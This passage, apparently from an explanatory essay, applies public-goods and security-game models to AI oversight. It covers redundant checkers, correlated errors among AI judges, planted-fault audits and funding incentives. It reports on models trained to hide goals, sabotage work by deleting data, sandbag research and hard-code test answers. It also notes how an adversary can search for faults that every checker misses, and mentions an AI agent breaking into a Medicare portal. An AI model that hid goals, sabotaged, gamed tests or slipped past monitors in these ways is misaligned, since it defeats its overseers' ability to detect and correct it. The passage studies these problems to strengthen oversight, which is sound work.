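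Clark and Konrad (2007), in *Asymmetric Conflict*, modelled a defender who must hold every front against an attacker who needs to win only one. Each side decides how much to spend on each front, and its chance of winning there equals its share of the total spent there. *The Attack and Defense of Weakest-Link Networks* works through an example with four fronts, where holding all four is worth 200 to the defender and breaking through is worth 40 to the attacker. In equilibrium, the defender outspends the attacker five to one on every front and so wins each with probability 5/6. The probability of winning all four is (5/6)⁴, or 48%.

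If the attacker's prize doubles to 80, the defender's expected gain falls to zero, and 17% of the time the defender does best to give up and spend nothing. In general, this happens when the defender's prize is less than n − 1 times the attacker's, where n is the number of fronts. Defending the forty servers would therefore be worthwhile only if their safety mattered at least 39 times as much to the defender as a break-in did to the attacker. The contest is more even on a single front, where Varian finds that an attacker gives up if effort costs the attacker more, relative to the prize, than it costs the defender.

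These figures depend on a model in which the attacker does best by spreading effort evenly over all the targets. When 96 students played the game for money, the attackers went for a single target almost 45% of the time, and both sides spent more than the theory predicted. But the defender's disadvantage does not depend on the attacker spreading effort. In another version of the game, where whoever spends more on a target is certain to win it, the attacker does best by attacking one target chosen at random, and the defender's expected gain again falls to zero once the attacker's prize is large enough.

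A defender with too few guards can still be unpredictable. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) proposes applying Stackelberg security games to the oversight of AI. In these games, the defender commits to a plan, which may be random, and the attacker studies the plan before choosing one target. The US Coast Guard and Los Angeles International Airport have used such games to schedule patrols. Kim and colleagues would use them to decide which training data to audit and where to send a limited number of reviewers.

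Suppose one reviewer has to cover two uses of a model and can watch only one each day, but catches all sabotage there. Undetected sabotage would do $100,000 of damage in the first use and $50,000 in the second. If the reviewer always watches the first, a saboteur who knows this will attack the second and do $50,000 of damage. Splitting the days evenly is no better, since an attack on the first use then does $50,000 of damage on average. The best plan is to watch the first use on a random two-thirds of days and the second on the rest. The expected damage is then about $33,000 in either place, so the saboteur gains nothing by choosing between them. In a weakest-link structure, a good allocation makes every place equally unattractive to attack, which may require very unequal effort.

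Kim and colleagues report no test results for their proposal, and they acknowledge that real auditors would struggle to put numbers on the damage. They also concede that few opponents could observe the whole plan, but they argue that a plan that works against a well-informed opponent should also work against an ignorant one.

An opponent can also undermine redundant checks at a single post. The 72% that three independent checkers catch is an average over many kinds of problem. An opponent who can choose which kind to cause, and can test options in advance, will look for one that all three miss. If such a problem exists and the opponent finds it, the chance of detecting it is zero, even if the checkers' average is high.

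### Twelve units of effort

Suppose a funder can buy twelve units of effort and divide them among three parties. The efforts combine into X, and the probability of catching a problem is 1 − exp(−X/4).

| Division of the effort | Summation | Best shot | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 0, 0 | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| 6, 4, 2 | 95% | 78% | 39% |
| 4, 4, 4 | 95% | 63% | 63% |

Under summation, X is 12 in every row. Under best shot, dividing the twelve units equally among the three parties wastes eight of them, because two of the parties find only what the third finds anyway. Under weakest link, giving all twelve to one party achieves nothing, because the problem gets past one of the others.

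The even split gives at least 63% under all three formulas, so a funder who cannot tell which structure applies might choose it. But that figure is too high if the three parties guard checkpoints that must all hold and that fail independently. Each checkpoint then holds with a probability of 63%, and all three hold with a probability of only 0.63³, or 25%. If the route that one checkpoint guards were closed, that checkpoint would no longer be needed, and giving six units to each of the other two would raise the probability to 60% with the same total effort.

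## Measuring whether another checker adds anything

A funder considering a second checker needs to know what share of the first checker's misses the second would catch. The second checker's overall catch rate doesn't measure this.

A second checker may add little because both checkers overlook the same problems, however hard they work, or because each works less hard when the other is there. Hiring someone with a different background helps with shared blind spots but not with reduced effort, so it is worth finding out which is the cause.

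### Planting known faults

The most direct test is to plant faults, let each checker search separately, and record who finds which. Suppose a developer plants 100 faults. One auditor finds 60 and another finds 50, with 45 in common. The second auditor has added only 5, for a total of 65. If their misses had been independent, the second would have found half of the 40 faults the first missed, for a total of 80.

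Airports plant faults during ordinary work by having X-ray machines at baggage checkpoints insert fake images of threats among the real bags, as Cymek (2024) describes in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*. The fakes also keep the screeners alert, because people who rarely find anything tend to miss the few threats that do appear.

In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Anthropic tested AI agents as auditors by planting faults in models for them to find. One agent had to work out a goal that researchers had trained a model to conceal. Single runs succeeded 13% of the time, partly because the agent tended to fixate on an early guess. When the researchers ran many copies in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

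That is a large gain, but if the runs' misses were independent and the pooling step always recognised a correct answer, four runs would have been enough to achieve it, and ten would have reached 75%. Either the copies often made the same wrong guesses, or some of them found the right answer and the pooling step failed to pick it out. We can't tell which from the two success rates alone.

Another of Anthropic's agents held hundreds of conversations with each model, looking for worrying behaviour, and found seven of ten planted behaviours. A person still had to review the many transcripts it produced. One reader commented that the missed behaviours included deliberately poor work on research and hard-coded answers to tests, which may be more dangerous than most of what the agent found. A catch rate counts every fault equally, so the list of misses is also worth reading.

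The test should include some clean systems, because otherwise a checker who flags everything gets a perfect score. In January 2026 Anthropic described a blind test with five models, three of which it had trained to sabotage work inside the company, for example by deleting data. A human auditor working with an auditing agent identified all three and cleared the other two. This is encouraging, but someone who knew there were three and guessed at random would be right one time in ten, and the three models had not been trained to hide their sabotage.

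Planted faults may also be easier or harder to find than natural ones. In *AuditBench*, Conmy, Bowman and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it does not admit to when asked. Auditing succeeded more often when models had learned the behaviour from synthetic documents than from demonstrations. Training the models more thoroughly not to confess made the audits harder still. So a catch rate on planted faults depends on how the faults were planted as well as on the auditor. The overlap between two auditors may be a more reliable result, if it stays about the same when researchers plant the faults in different ways.

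### Estimating what nobody has found

A developer who doesn't want to plant faults in a system that people are using can still compare the faults two auditors find in it independently. Ecologists use a similar method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back, and see how many of the fish in a second catch are marked.

Suppose one auditor finds 20 problems and another finds 15, with 10 in common. The second auditor found half of the first one's 20. If the second auditor also found half of everything else, then 15 is half of the total, and the total is 30. In general, for n₁ and n₂ finds with m in common, the estimate is

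N = n₁ × n₂ / m = 20 × 15 / 10 = 30

The two auditors have found 25 different problems between them, so about 5 remain. That estimate is shaky because it would fall to 3 if both auditors had found 11 of the same problems instead of 10, and rise to 7 if they had found 9.

A worse difficulty is that some problems are harder than others for every auditor to find. Suppose a system has 50 easy problems, of which each auditor finds 80%, and 50 hard ones, of which each finds 20%. Each auditor then finds 50 problems. If two auditors work independently, they will have about 34 in common, 32 of them easy. The formula then gives a total of about 74, although there are 100. The auditors have found 66 between them, so they would expect about 8 more, but 34 remain.

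The estimate of the total number of problems is too low because easy problems inflate the overlap between the two auditors' findings, which makes each auditor look more thorough than they are. Problems that neither auditor could find do not affect the estimate. If neither auditor reads Welsh, for example, the estimate would be the same whether one flaw or a thousand appeared only in Welsh conversations.

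Auditors who divide the work between them cause the opposite error. Their findings overlap little because they looked in different places, so the estimate is too high. If both auditors searched the same material without sharing their findings, it is safest to treat the estimate as a minimum.

### AI models that make the same mistakes

The cheapest second checker is often another AI model, but it may share the first one's mistakes even if it comes from a different company. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choices among the wrong answers would have matched 33% of the time. On another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company matched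 more often, but so did pairs of accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for company and size.

These percentages measure how often two models' wrong answers match, which is different from how often both models are wrong. A checker that can only approve or object can miss a problem in only one way, by approving, so the number of problems both checkers miss matters more for oversight.

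Joint misses need a correction for accuracy, because two very good models will agree most of the time simply by being right. Two models that are each right 90% of the time, independently, will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. A common measure of similarity compares the agreement that researchers observe with the agreement they would expect:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

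If the two models actually agree on 91% of questions, κ is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. Independent models score 0 and models that always succeed and fail together score 1. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) refined this measure to also use the probabilities that models assign to their answers and to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement. They applied it to 130 models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. They also found that AI judges gave higher marks to models resembling themselves, even after controlling for those models' accuracy. Their data came from multiple-choice tests, and they could not establish why the mistakes converge.

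Hossain, Yousefi and Lim found the same pattern in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026). They asked three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to pick the better of two answers. The models were right 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. At an error rate of 8%, two such models are both wrong on about 5 questions in 100, compared with fewer than one if their errors were independent. A second judge of this kind could therefore correct only about 3 of the first one's 8 errors.

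Statisticians convert such a correlation into an equivalent number of independent checkers. For n checkers whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, it is

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Hossain and colleagues also tested a panel of ten judges built from five small models that anyone can download. The judges' average correlation was 0.21, which makes the ten worth about 3.5 independent judges. Twenty judges with the same correlation would be worth 4, and a panel of any size would be worth at most 1/ρ, or 4.8. The formula describes how reliable the average of the votes is, but does not predict how often the majority will be right.

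Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found an even lower figure of about 2.2 independent votes for nine models from seven families, which judged whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Part of this may reflect the answer key, which was the majority view of 100 people who disagreed on many items. A model that sides with a large minority of them is "wrong" only in a weak sense. Still, the panel barely beat its best member on the main test (72.0% against 71.8%) and did worse than the best single model on another (77.7% against 84.2%).

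A weaker model can be useful if it makes different mistakes. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, the errors of leading models and small ones had a correlation of only 0.07. Adding five small judges to six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. But a majority vote of this mixed group was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models from different companies, because the small models were wrong more often and their votes counted equally. On a second set of questions, where the leading models were only slightly better than the small ones, the mixed group did best. A weak checker that makes different mistakes may be more useful if it raises objections for someone else to examine than if it votes.

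That works only if someone can tell a good objection from a bad one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of legal questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. That figure is weak evidence of untapped knowledge, because 15 people guessing at random among four options would include a correct answer 98.7% of the time. A right answer somewhere in the group is of little use unless someone can recognise it. Oversight has an advantage when a checker can prove its objection, for example with a request that makes the model leak a password every time, because one correct alarm can then outweigh 14 mistaken approvals.

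Running the same model several times is even cheaper. Watts and Sokol (2026), in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, had six copies of a checker examine each reply from a customer service bot that was supposed to keep a password secret. A reply went out if at least four copies approved it. This cut an attack's success rate from 22% to 3.2%. Assuming that all leaky replies were equally easy to catch gave an estimate of about 2.2%, while allowing for some being harder to catch gave 4.2%. In their other task, which involved a maths problem, the simpler estimate was about right.

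Adding copies of the checker helps a lot when its misses are mostly random. Watts and Sokol calculate that enough copies could bring failures down to one in a trillion, at about 160 times the cost of an unchecked reply. But their calculation for the password task rests on 50 sample replies. If one leaky reply in ten thousand has wording that fools the checker every time, the sample would probably not include it, and extra copies would never catch it. This can't happen if the reply with the highest approval rate is safe, but Watts and Sokol acknowledge that nobody can fully guarantee that.

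### Guards who rely on each other

When six copies of a model examine the same reply separately, none of them slacks off because the others are checking too, though people might. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American nuclear sites rushed to add guards, and Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that more guards could mean less security. One of the new guards might be working for the attackers, a site that feels well protected might take more risks, and guards might shirk, each counting on the others to stay alert.

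To illustrate shirking, Sagan assumed that a lone guard is 75% effective and that each added guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that the conclusion depends on how the loss is modelled, and tried multiplying each guard's effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95 for each added guard instead. If the guards otherwise succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one does the job is as follows.

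| Guards | Each loses 15 points per added guard | Each keeps 85% per added guard | Each keeps 95% per added guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Even on Sagan's assumptions, a second guard is worth having. The collapse to zero at six guards comes from subtracting a fixed amount for each added guard, which Bunn finds implausible because many sites employ large guard forces. Bunn says a larger force can also raise morale. Guards at some nuclear plants had said they would probably run from a serious attack because they would be hopelessly outgunned, and a larger force might stand and fight. Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated a simple security system in *How a System Backfires*, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses.

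Bunn's main point is that nobody knew the real shape of the curve, and that American nuclear sites could measure it using the mock attacks they already stage. But guards know when these exercises are happening, so they are unlikely to shirk during them. Unannounced planted faults, like the fake images in baggage scans, avoid this problem.

Shirking can also be a rational choice. *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting, 2003) models a political leader who decides how many agencies should handle the same task. The agencies have their own policy preferences and choose what to do or how hard to work. Duplication can help a leader whose aims differ from the agencies' aims. It helps less if even one agency wants roughly what the leader wants, and several agencies may then achieve less than one because each leaves the work to the others.

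A simpler example than Ting's shows how this can happen. Suppose an inspector gains $1,000 if anyone catches a fault, and a check that is certain to catch it costs the inspector $400. A lone inspector always checks. Two inspectors who behave alike will each check 60% of the time, because at that rate an inspector averages $600 whether or not they check. Neither checks 16% of the time, so together they miss 16% of the faults that a lone inspector would catch.

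Ting also finds that duplication may be unnecessary if the leader can take the task away from an agency. For oversight of AI, this suggests that a second auditor is most useful when the available auditors are hard to replace and have reasons to overlook problems, for instance because the developer pays them.

### What happens when two people watch the same machine

Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, looked for shirking in a simulated chemical plant. Their 36 participants verified an automatic system's decisions while doing two other tasks. People who worked alone fully checked 112 of 144 decisions on average. People who believed that a partner was also checking, and that only the team's result would count, checked 85. Counting every decision that at least one member checked, pairs averaged 125, which was not significantly more than people working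 alone.

The researchers concluded that loafing had cancelled out the benefit of a second person. That is a little too strong, since an experiment of this size could easily miss a real gain. Two people who each checked 112 decisions independently would have covered about 137 between them. Taken at face value, the pairs achieved about half of the gain expected from independence and full effort. Overlap does not explain the shortfall, because two people who each check 85 decisions at random would cover only about 119, fewer than the pairs did.

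This comparison separates the two reasons a second checker may add little. If each person does less work in a pair than alone, the problem is reduced effort. If each does as much as before but the pair finds little more than one person would, the problem is that their findings overlap.

Two years later, *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) tested a remedy in a larger project. Participants who expected only a team evaluation found 25% fewer failures of the automatic system than people working alone, and their pairs again did no better than individuals. Participants who had a partner but expected feedback on their own performance worked about as hard as people working alone, and their pairs found more failures than individuals did. The two team conditions differed only in whether participants expected individual feedback, which costs much less to provide than a third checker.

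People do not always loaf, even without such feedback. In Cymek's 2024 experiments, people searched simulated mammograms for a letter E hidden in visual noise, and had no other task. In the first experiment, partners worked one after the other without seeing each other's marks, and neither slackened. People working alone found 40% of the letters and pairs found 71%, slightly more than the 65% expected from two independent people. Pairs also raised more false alarms, averaging 3.0 over 320 images compared with 1.6 for people working alone. Partners missed the same letters about as often as chance would predict, probably because people missed letters through haste or bad luck. Several participants found each letter, so none was impossible to see.

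In the second experiment, the second inspector saw marks that supposedly came from the first. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, against 8.9 seconds for first inspectors, but this was not significantly less than people working alone. In the last part, the marks stopped, as if the first inspector had become tired, and the pairs still found 67% of the letters. Hiding the first inspector's results therefore made little difference to what the pairs found. Hiding them mattered more in an earlier study with several tasks at once, where second inspectors who could see a reliable partner's decisions checked far less.

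### Replacing a second reader of mammograms

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Gommers and colleagues, in a trial published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, compared this practice with AI-supported reading among about 106,000 women. The AI gave each examination a risk score and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read most of the examinations, and two read the riskiest. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the standard group, with no more false alarms. Interim results had shown that the AI cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

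The trial gives good evidence that screening programmes can drop the second radiologist for most women if AI supports the first one in this way. It does not show that AI can read mammograms by itself, because a radiologist looked at every examination, or that second readers are useless, because the riskiest examinations still had two. No group had a single unaided radiologist, and none had two radiologists who both used AI on every examination. So the trial does not show how much of the gain came from the marks and how much from giving the riskiest cases more attention, or how often the AI and the radiologists miss the same cancers.

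The detection rates also depend on what counts as a miss. Nobody knows how many cancers were present at screening, so the researchers counted as missed those that doctors diagnosed before the next screening was due. There were 12% fewer of these in the AI group, though the difference was not statistically significant. If that had been the only change, the detection rate would have risen from 73.8% to about 76%. The rest of the rise came from extra cancers that screening found, about 29% more than in the other group if the groups were the same size. Some of these would have become dangerous later, so finding them early may save lives, but others might never have caused harm. Only longer follow-up can show how many there were of each.

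## Predicting how much oversight will be supplied

A second checker who would catch many of the first one's misses helps only if someone pays for the work. Varian's model predicts how much work the parties will pay for. Party i's payoff is P(X)vᵢ − cᵢxᵢ, so it adds effort until the cost of another unit would exceed that unit's value to the party.

Suppose ten companies rely on the same AI model. Catching a serious fault in it is worth 4 to each of them, and a unit of checking costs 1 (in tens of thousands of dollars, say). The chance of catching the fault is

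P(X) = 1 − exp(−X)

which is the curve for independent searches. At any level X, a little more protection raises this chance at a rate of exp(−X).

### When efforts add up

Under summation, a small increase in one company's effort is worth 4 exp(−X) per unit to that company and costs it 1 per unit. The companies therefore stop adding effort when exp(−X) has fallen to ¼. Total effort is then X = ln 4, or about 1.39 units, which gives a 75% chance of catching the fault. For the best outcome across all ten companies, effort should continue until 40 exp(−X) = 1. X is then ln 40, or about 3.69 units, and the chance of catching the fault is 97.5%.

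The extra 2.3 units of effort would bring the companies a total benefit of 9, about four times what the effort costs. But no single company would gain more than 0.9, so none of them buys it.

For n identical parties, the equilibrium chance of catching a fault is 1 − c/v and the best is 1 − c/(nv). Since n doesn't appear in the first formula, a hundred companies would still catch 75% of faults, although it would now be worth catching 99.75%. If a charity pays for one unit of checking, the companies cut their own checking by one unit between them, and the total stays at 1.39. Only a gift of more than 1.39 units would raise the total.

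When the parties differ, the one with the highest ratio of value to cost supplies all the effort. If one company values a catch at 5, it wants an 80% chance of a catch and pays for all of it, because the others are content with 75%. The company that does the work may not be the one that can do it most cheaply. Suppose a bank values a catch at 20 and pays 2 per unit of effort, while a software firm values it at 4 and pays 1. The bank has the higher ratio, so it supplies all the effort, at twice the software firm's price per unit.

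Timing can make the shortfall worse. Suppose two companies value a catch at 5 and 4. If they choose at the same time, the first supplies 80% detection and keeps 2.39 after paying for it. If the first must set its testing budget before the other, and the other can see that budget, the first does better to spend nothing, because the other then supplies 75% and the first keeps 3.75. The first would still pay for testing itself only if it valued a catch at about 15 or more. Varian shows that taking turns never raises the total under summation, and advises letting the party with the lower ratio go first.

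### When the smallest effort counts

Under weakest link, each company does best to match the others, as long as they do no more than 1.39 units each. At 1.39 units, the chance of catching the fault is 75%, as under summation, but under weakest link this is also the best level for the companies as a group. Raising protection by one unit requires a unit from every company, so it costs the group 10 instead of 1. The group's best level therefore solves 40 exp(−X) = 10, which has the same solution as the individual company's condition, 4 exp(−X) = 1.

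However, every lower level of equal effort is also an equilibrium, including no effort. If nine companies do nothing, the tenth gains nothing by checking. Ten companies could stay at 30% for years, although all would prefer 75%, because no company can improve the outcome alone.

Hirshleifer took the highest equilibrium as the likely outcome, and Varian finds this natural because everyone is better off there. Hirshleifer also used the weakest-link case to explain why people behave unselfishly in disasters, when a community's survival may depend on each person doing their duty. Varian adds that the highest equilibrium is the only one if the parties act in turn and can see each other's efforts. The first company can then safely do 1.39 units because the rest will gain by matching it.

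Cornes and Hartley are more doubtful, because of laboratory results and a calculation. They start with a structure that is almost weakest-link and has a single equilibrium, then move it towards the pure weakest-link case. The equilibrium they reach is below the highest one in the pure case, and it falls as the number of parties grows. With the values and costs used here, their method gives a 50% chance of catching the fault with two companies, 25% with three and zero with four or more.

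Under the pure weakest-link formula, protection depends only on the smallest effort. If ten companies make equal efforts and one cuts its effort slightly, protection falls by the full amount of the cut. In a structure that is nearly weakest-link, protection depends a little on each of the ten efforts, so it falls by only about a tenth of the cut. Every company then has reason to cut its effort and save money. Since few real systems depend on exactly the smallest effort, the equilibrium with the highest effort is an optimistic forecast for a large group.

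Even the highest equilibrium falls short of the best supply when the companies differ. If checking costs one company 2 per unit instead of 1, that company will do only 0.69 units, and everybody's chance drops to 50%. The best supply falls much less, to 72.5%, because the total cost of raising protection by a unit rises only from 10 to 11. If checking costs that company 4 per unit, it does none and the chance is zero, while the best supply is still 67.5%. Under summation, neither change would matter, because the other nine companies would do the checking.

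Brooks makes the same point about the dykes. If the residents are all alike, they may well build to the efficient height, but one resident who values a dyke at less than it costs can leave the whole coast undefended.

The more companies there are, the more likely it is that at least one has an unusually high cost. Suppose each company's unit cost is equally likely to be anything between 0.5 and 1.5, and the companies know each other's costs. The average chances of catching the fault are as follows.

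| Companies | Summation, equilibrium | Summation, best | Weakest link, highest equilibrium | Weakest link, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79.2% | 89.6% | 70.8% | 75.0% |
| 10 | 85.2% | 98.5% | 64.8% | 75.0% |
| 50 | 87.0% | 99.7% | 63.0% | 75.0% |

Protection depends on the company with the lowest cost under summation and the company with the highest cost under weakest link. A larger group probably includes a company with a lower cost, which affects protection under summation. With fifty companies, the shortfall is almost as large under weakest link as under summation.

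A company rarely knows how much checking costs the others. Barbieri and Malueg show in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information and the "Weakest Link"* that when costs are private, even the best weakest-link equilibrium is inefficient, although the parties are alike before they learn their own costs. A company with low costs has to consider that another may do very little, which would waste most of its own effort.

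### When one audit is enough

Under best shot, one company supplies 1.39 units and the other nine supply nothing. The equilibrium gives 75% and the best supply gives 97.5%, the same as under summation, but the companies must settle which of them does the work.

Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, described what can happen when a group hasn't settled who will do a job. One volunteer is enough to benefit the whole group, but each member would rather someone else did it. Suppose one full audit costs c, protects all the companies, and is worth b to each of them. The companies decide at the same time whether to do it, without talking, and all behave alike.

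If each company skips the audit with probability q, the chance that all the others skip it is qⁿ⁻¹. A company that orders the audit pays c for certain, but gains b only if nobody else would have ordered one. It is indifferent between ordering and skipping when

c = b × qⁿ⁻¹

so q is (c/b)^(1/(n−1)), and the chance that nobody orders an audit is

qⁿ = (c/b)^(n/(n−1))

The two inspectors who each checked 60% of the time were playing this game, with c/b at 0.4. The results below are for an audit that costs a quarter of what it is worth to each company.

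| Companies | Chance that a given company orders the audit | Chance that nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 6% |
| 5 | 29% | 18% |
| 10 | 14% | 21% |
| 50 | 3% | 24% |

Surprisingly, adding potential volunteers makes it more likely that nobody acts. For any one company, the chance that all the others do nothing is 25% whatever the size of the group, because at any other figure the company would have a clear reason to act or not to act. The overall chance that nobody acts is below 25% only because the company itself might act, and it becomes less likely to do so as the group grows.

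The companies also waste money on duplicate audits. With ten companies, b = 4 and c = 1, nobody orders an audit 21% of the time, exactly one company does 36% of the time, and two or more do 43% of the time. As Diekmann pointed out, each company's expected gain is b − c, the same as if it ordered its own audit every time. The ten together expect to gain 30, compared with 39 if they had agreed on a single audit.

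The formula applies only if the audit is worth its price to each company separately. The customer service companies with $100 each at risk would never order a $50,000 test, even if there were only one of them.

Archetti (2009), in *The volunteer's dilemma and the optimal size of a social group*, applied the game to animals that warn each other of predators, where the one that calls may draw attention to itself. Coordination helps a great deal. Florida scrub jays, for example, take turns as sentinels, with little overlap. If some animals lose less by volunteering than others, the one that loses least can be expected to act first.

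Archetti also asked what happens when the group needs several volunteers, as it would if an alarm rule required several objections. In a group of 20, failure was most likely when an intermediate number of volunteers was needed. If one is enough, each member is another chance to get one. If nearly everybody is needed, each member knows that staying out would probably make the group fail.

Real groups may do better than the formula predicts. *Let George Do It* notes that large groups that have overcome free riding are easy to find. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017) ran the game in a laboratory in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*. As predicted, people volunteered less in larger groups, but larger groups also ended up with no volunteers less often.

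A party with a large enough stake also removes the uncertainty about who will act. Cornes and Hartley show that such a party is the only provider in any equilibrium, because it would rather pay for oversight itself than accept the lower level another party would choose. If ten companies can each buy as much or as little checking as they like, and nine of them value a catch at 4, the tenth must value it at about 15 or more to be the only provider in every equilibrium. If it values a catch at 20, it supplies 95% detection, close to the 98.2% that would be best for all ten companies together.

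### Which structure falls furthest short

Economists disagree about how the three structures rank by undersupply. Hirshleifer concluded in 1983 that undersupply is considerably milder under weakest link than under summation, and worse under best shot. Varian finds no difference between best shot and summation. In a 2021 survey, Buchholz and Sandler write that summation generally suffers most from free riding.

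Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about costs and stakes. Varian assumes that every unit of effort costs a party the same, while Hirshleifer's 1985 correction assumes that each further unit costs more than the last. The table gives the undersupply for the ten companies under each assumption, in percentage points of detection. In the second case, an effort of x costs x²/2. The figures assume that the companies reach the highest equilibrium under weakest link and avoid duplicate work under best shot.

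| Stakes and costs | Summation | Best shot | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal stakes, constant unit cost | 22.5 | 22.5 | 0 |
| Equal stakes, rising unit cost | 5.6 | 23.3 | 0 |
| One stake ten times the others, constant unit cost | 1.2 | 1.2 | 11.8 |
| One stake ten times the others, rising unit cost | 3.5 | 2.6 | 9.3 |

The top row shows Varian's result, and the second shows Hirshleifer's ranking. When unit costs rise with the amount of checking, all ten companies do some under summation, because the first hours are cheap for each of them, and together they reach 93%. Under best shot, the companies' hours can't be added together, so one company has to do the whole job at increasing cost, and it stops at 70%.

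With rising costs and one party holding a very large stake, summation does slightly worse than best shot, as Buchholz and Sandler would expect. Their survey is about countries, whose stakes and resources differ enormously. Under best shot, the large party supplies most of what is needed, and help from the others would add nothing. Summation does worse because the others' help would be useful there, but they provide too little of it.

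Weakest link does worst in both bottom rows, although nobody there is free riding. Each of the nine small companies does as much as is worthwhile for it, and the large one cannot increase protection by doing more itself. Ranking the structures by free riding can therefore give a different order from ranking them by undersupply, and undersupply matters more to somebody designing oversight. The common view that weakest link is the mild case is reliable only when the parties have similar stakes and costs and can coordinate on the highest equilibrium.

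Constant unit costs seem a fair assumption where AI models do the checking, since the hundredth run costs about as much as the first. Rising unit costs fit work that needs scarce specialists, since each additional one is harder to find and more expensive to hire. When stakes are equal, best shot does worse than the table shows if the parties cannot agree who should act, because they face the volunteer's dilemma. A party with ten times the others' stake would act even without an agreement.

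Sometimes only one party can do the job, as when OpenAI alone knew about the break-in at the Medicare portal. The structure then makes no difference, but that party still supplies too little oversight. If it bears a tenth of the total loss, and its value and cost are 4 and 1, it supplies 75% when 97.5% would be best. Ten equal companies together supply the same 75% under summation.

### What a provider earns from a safer model

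In these examples, the party that does the checking earns nothing from the others who benefit. An AI developer, by contrast, can charge its customers more for a safer model. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, asks how much of the problem this solves.

Tsoy models a provider whose language model serves several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. The chatbot might give a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, which would hurt the agency's reputation. The provider first decides how much safety training to do. Each firm then bargains with it over an access fee, decides whether to add safety training of its own, and competes for customers. In the basic version, accidents cost the provider nothing directly, so it cares about safety only because a safer model brings in higher fees.

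The provider's training improves the model for every firm, while a firm's own training helps only that firm. If the provider trains on n examples and a firm adds k of its own, the firm's level of safety depends on

k + n^ρ

where ρ is between 0 and 1, because general examples are less useful to a travel agency than examples from its own bookings. This is a form of summation, and the firms respond much as Varian's parties do. When the provider does more, they do less, though the total never falls.

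The fees improve on Varian's result. Under summation, equilibrium detection stayed at 75% as more users joined, but Tsoy's provider collects a fee from each firm and so invests more as the number of firms grows. With enough firms, it may do all the safety training itself. In the ten-company example, a seller who could collect half of what a catch is worth to each company would have a stake of 20 and would supply 95% detection instead of 75%.

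But the provider still doesn't receive the full value of its work, because it has already spent the money when the bargaining begins and the firms keep part of the gain. As long as the firms do some training of their own, the provider always invests less than would maximize the industry's total profit. By Tsoy's formulas, a provider that charges subscriptions, has half of the bargaining power and faces a ρ of ½ will train on only a quarter as many examples as would be best for the industry. The firms would gain as a group by paying it to do more, but each negotiates separately.

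In that case users may be no less safe, because the firms make up the difference with their own training and reach the same total. But each firm pays separately for work that the provider could have done once for all of them, which is wasteful in the same way as the extra wall across the middle of Brooks's island.

The firms usually invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's profit, because a firm with a safer chatbot can win business from its rivals. This doesn't mean they invest too much, since industry profit leaves out effects on the public. Even Tsoy's main measure of welfare, which adds consumers' benefit from the firms' products, does not directly count harm to them from accidents. Competition can also reduce investment in safety, since firms with thin profits have less reason to invest in anything.

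Tsoy's results are theoretical and concern training an AI model to be safer, not looking for faults in it. They do not measure how much oversight companies buy or how much is missing. Tsoy's theoretical model also assumes that the firms are alike, and it covers common, limited errors such as toxic replies or unqualified advice, but not catastrophic risks. Fees reward a provider only for preventing losses that its customers would bear. The Australians whose records were behind the Medicare portal were not paying OpenAI for the agent that broke in, so no bargain over access fees would have included their potential losses.

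## How the predictions fare in experiments

Economists test such predictions by paying people, usually students, to play games with the same structures. Each player decides how much money or effort to put into a common project, and everyone shares in the return. Because the economists set the payoffs, they can calculate the equilibrium supply and the best supply exactly and compare both with what people do.

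### Two players

Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, had pairs of people play under all three structures, taking turns in some games and choosing simultaneously in others. The games with turns strongly confirmed the theoretical prediction that free riding would be lowest under weakest link and highest under best shot. Players who chose simultaneously only partly reached the theoretical ideal.

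Players who choose at the same time have to guess what the others will do, which gets harder as the group grows. Taking turns removes the guesswork, because the second player can see what the first has done.

### Why one low contributor is enough

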